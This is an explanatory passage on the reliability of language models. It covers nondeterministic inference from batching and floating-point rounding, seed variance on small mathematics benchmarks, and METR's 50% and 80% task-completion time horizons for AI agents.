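In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. According to *The Unseen Variable*, 1,000 replies to one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts. The lab, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes the differences to varying server load. The server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers.

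The order matters because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. In a language model, such errors are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, the same problem as with the fair coin at the edge of a grid cell. Every later token depends on the one picked, so the rest of the reply may be different.

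The lab's fix makes the order of additions independent of the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical, but the computation took longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for the lab's version and 34.35% on average for a later version in SGLang, a program for running language models.

When a model chooses tokens at random, its scores on small tests can vary widely. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compares nine models on three sets of mathematics problems, with 20 seeds each. The share of problems that a model solved at the first attempt had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. Much of this variation comes from the small size of the tests. One set has only 30 problems, and a model with an independent 50% chance of solving each one would have a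 standard deviation of about 9 points.

A reworded prompt is a different input, so a model that always gives the same reply to one wording may give a different answer to another. Repeating the same prompt does not test for this, and making the arithmetic deterministic does not prevent it. The certificates for text cover only a limited number of changed words.

### Task length and reliability

Variation between attempts also affects long tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% and 80% time horizons as the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

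In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of at least five. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the exact factor is uncertain.

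Reliability is also improving. Less than three weeks earlier, the longest 80% horizon had been 1.5 hours, and METR finds very similar trends at both levels of success. So models do become reliable at tasks of a given length, but later than they first succeed at them.

Instability accounts for only part of the gap. On tasks that take an expert between 1.5 and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results show variation between attempts, but the consistent failures may just mean that the model lacks a skill.

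No theorem about uniform stability, replicability or certified radii predicts the gap, because none of them includes task length or an agent's ability to notice and correct its own mistakes. In a simple model where an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. The larger ratio for Mythos Preview suggests that something else contributes, such as differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

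Many uses require far more than 80% reliability. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours and the fitted curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be about four minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.
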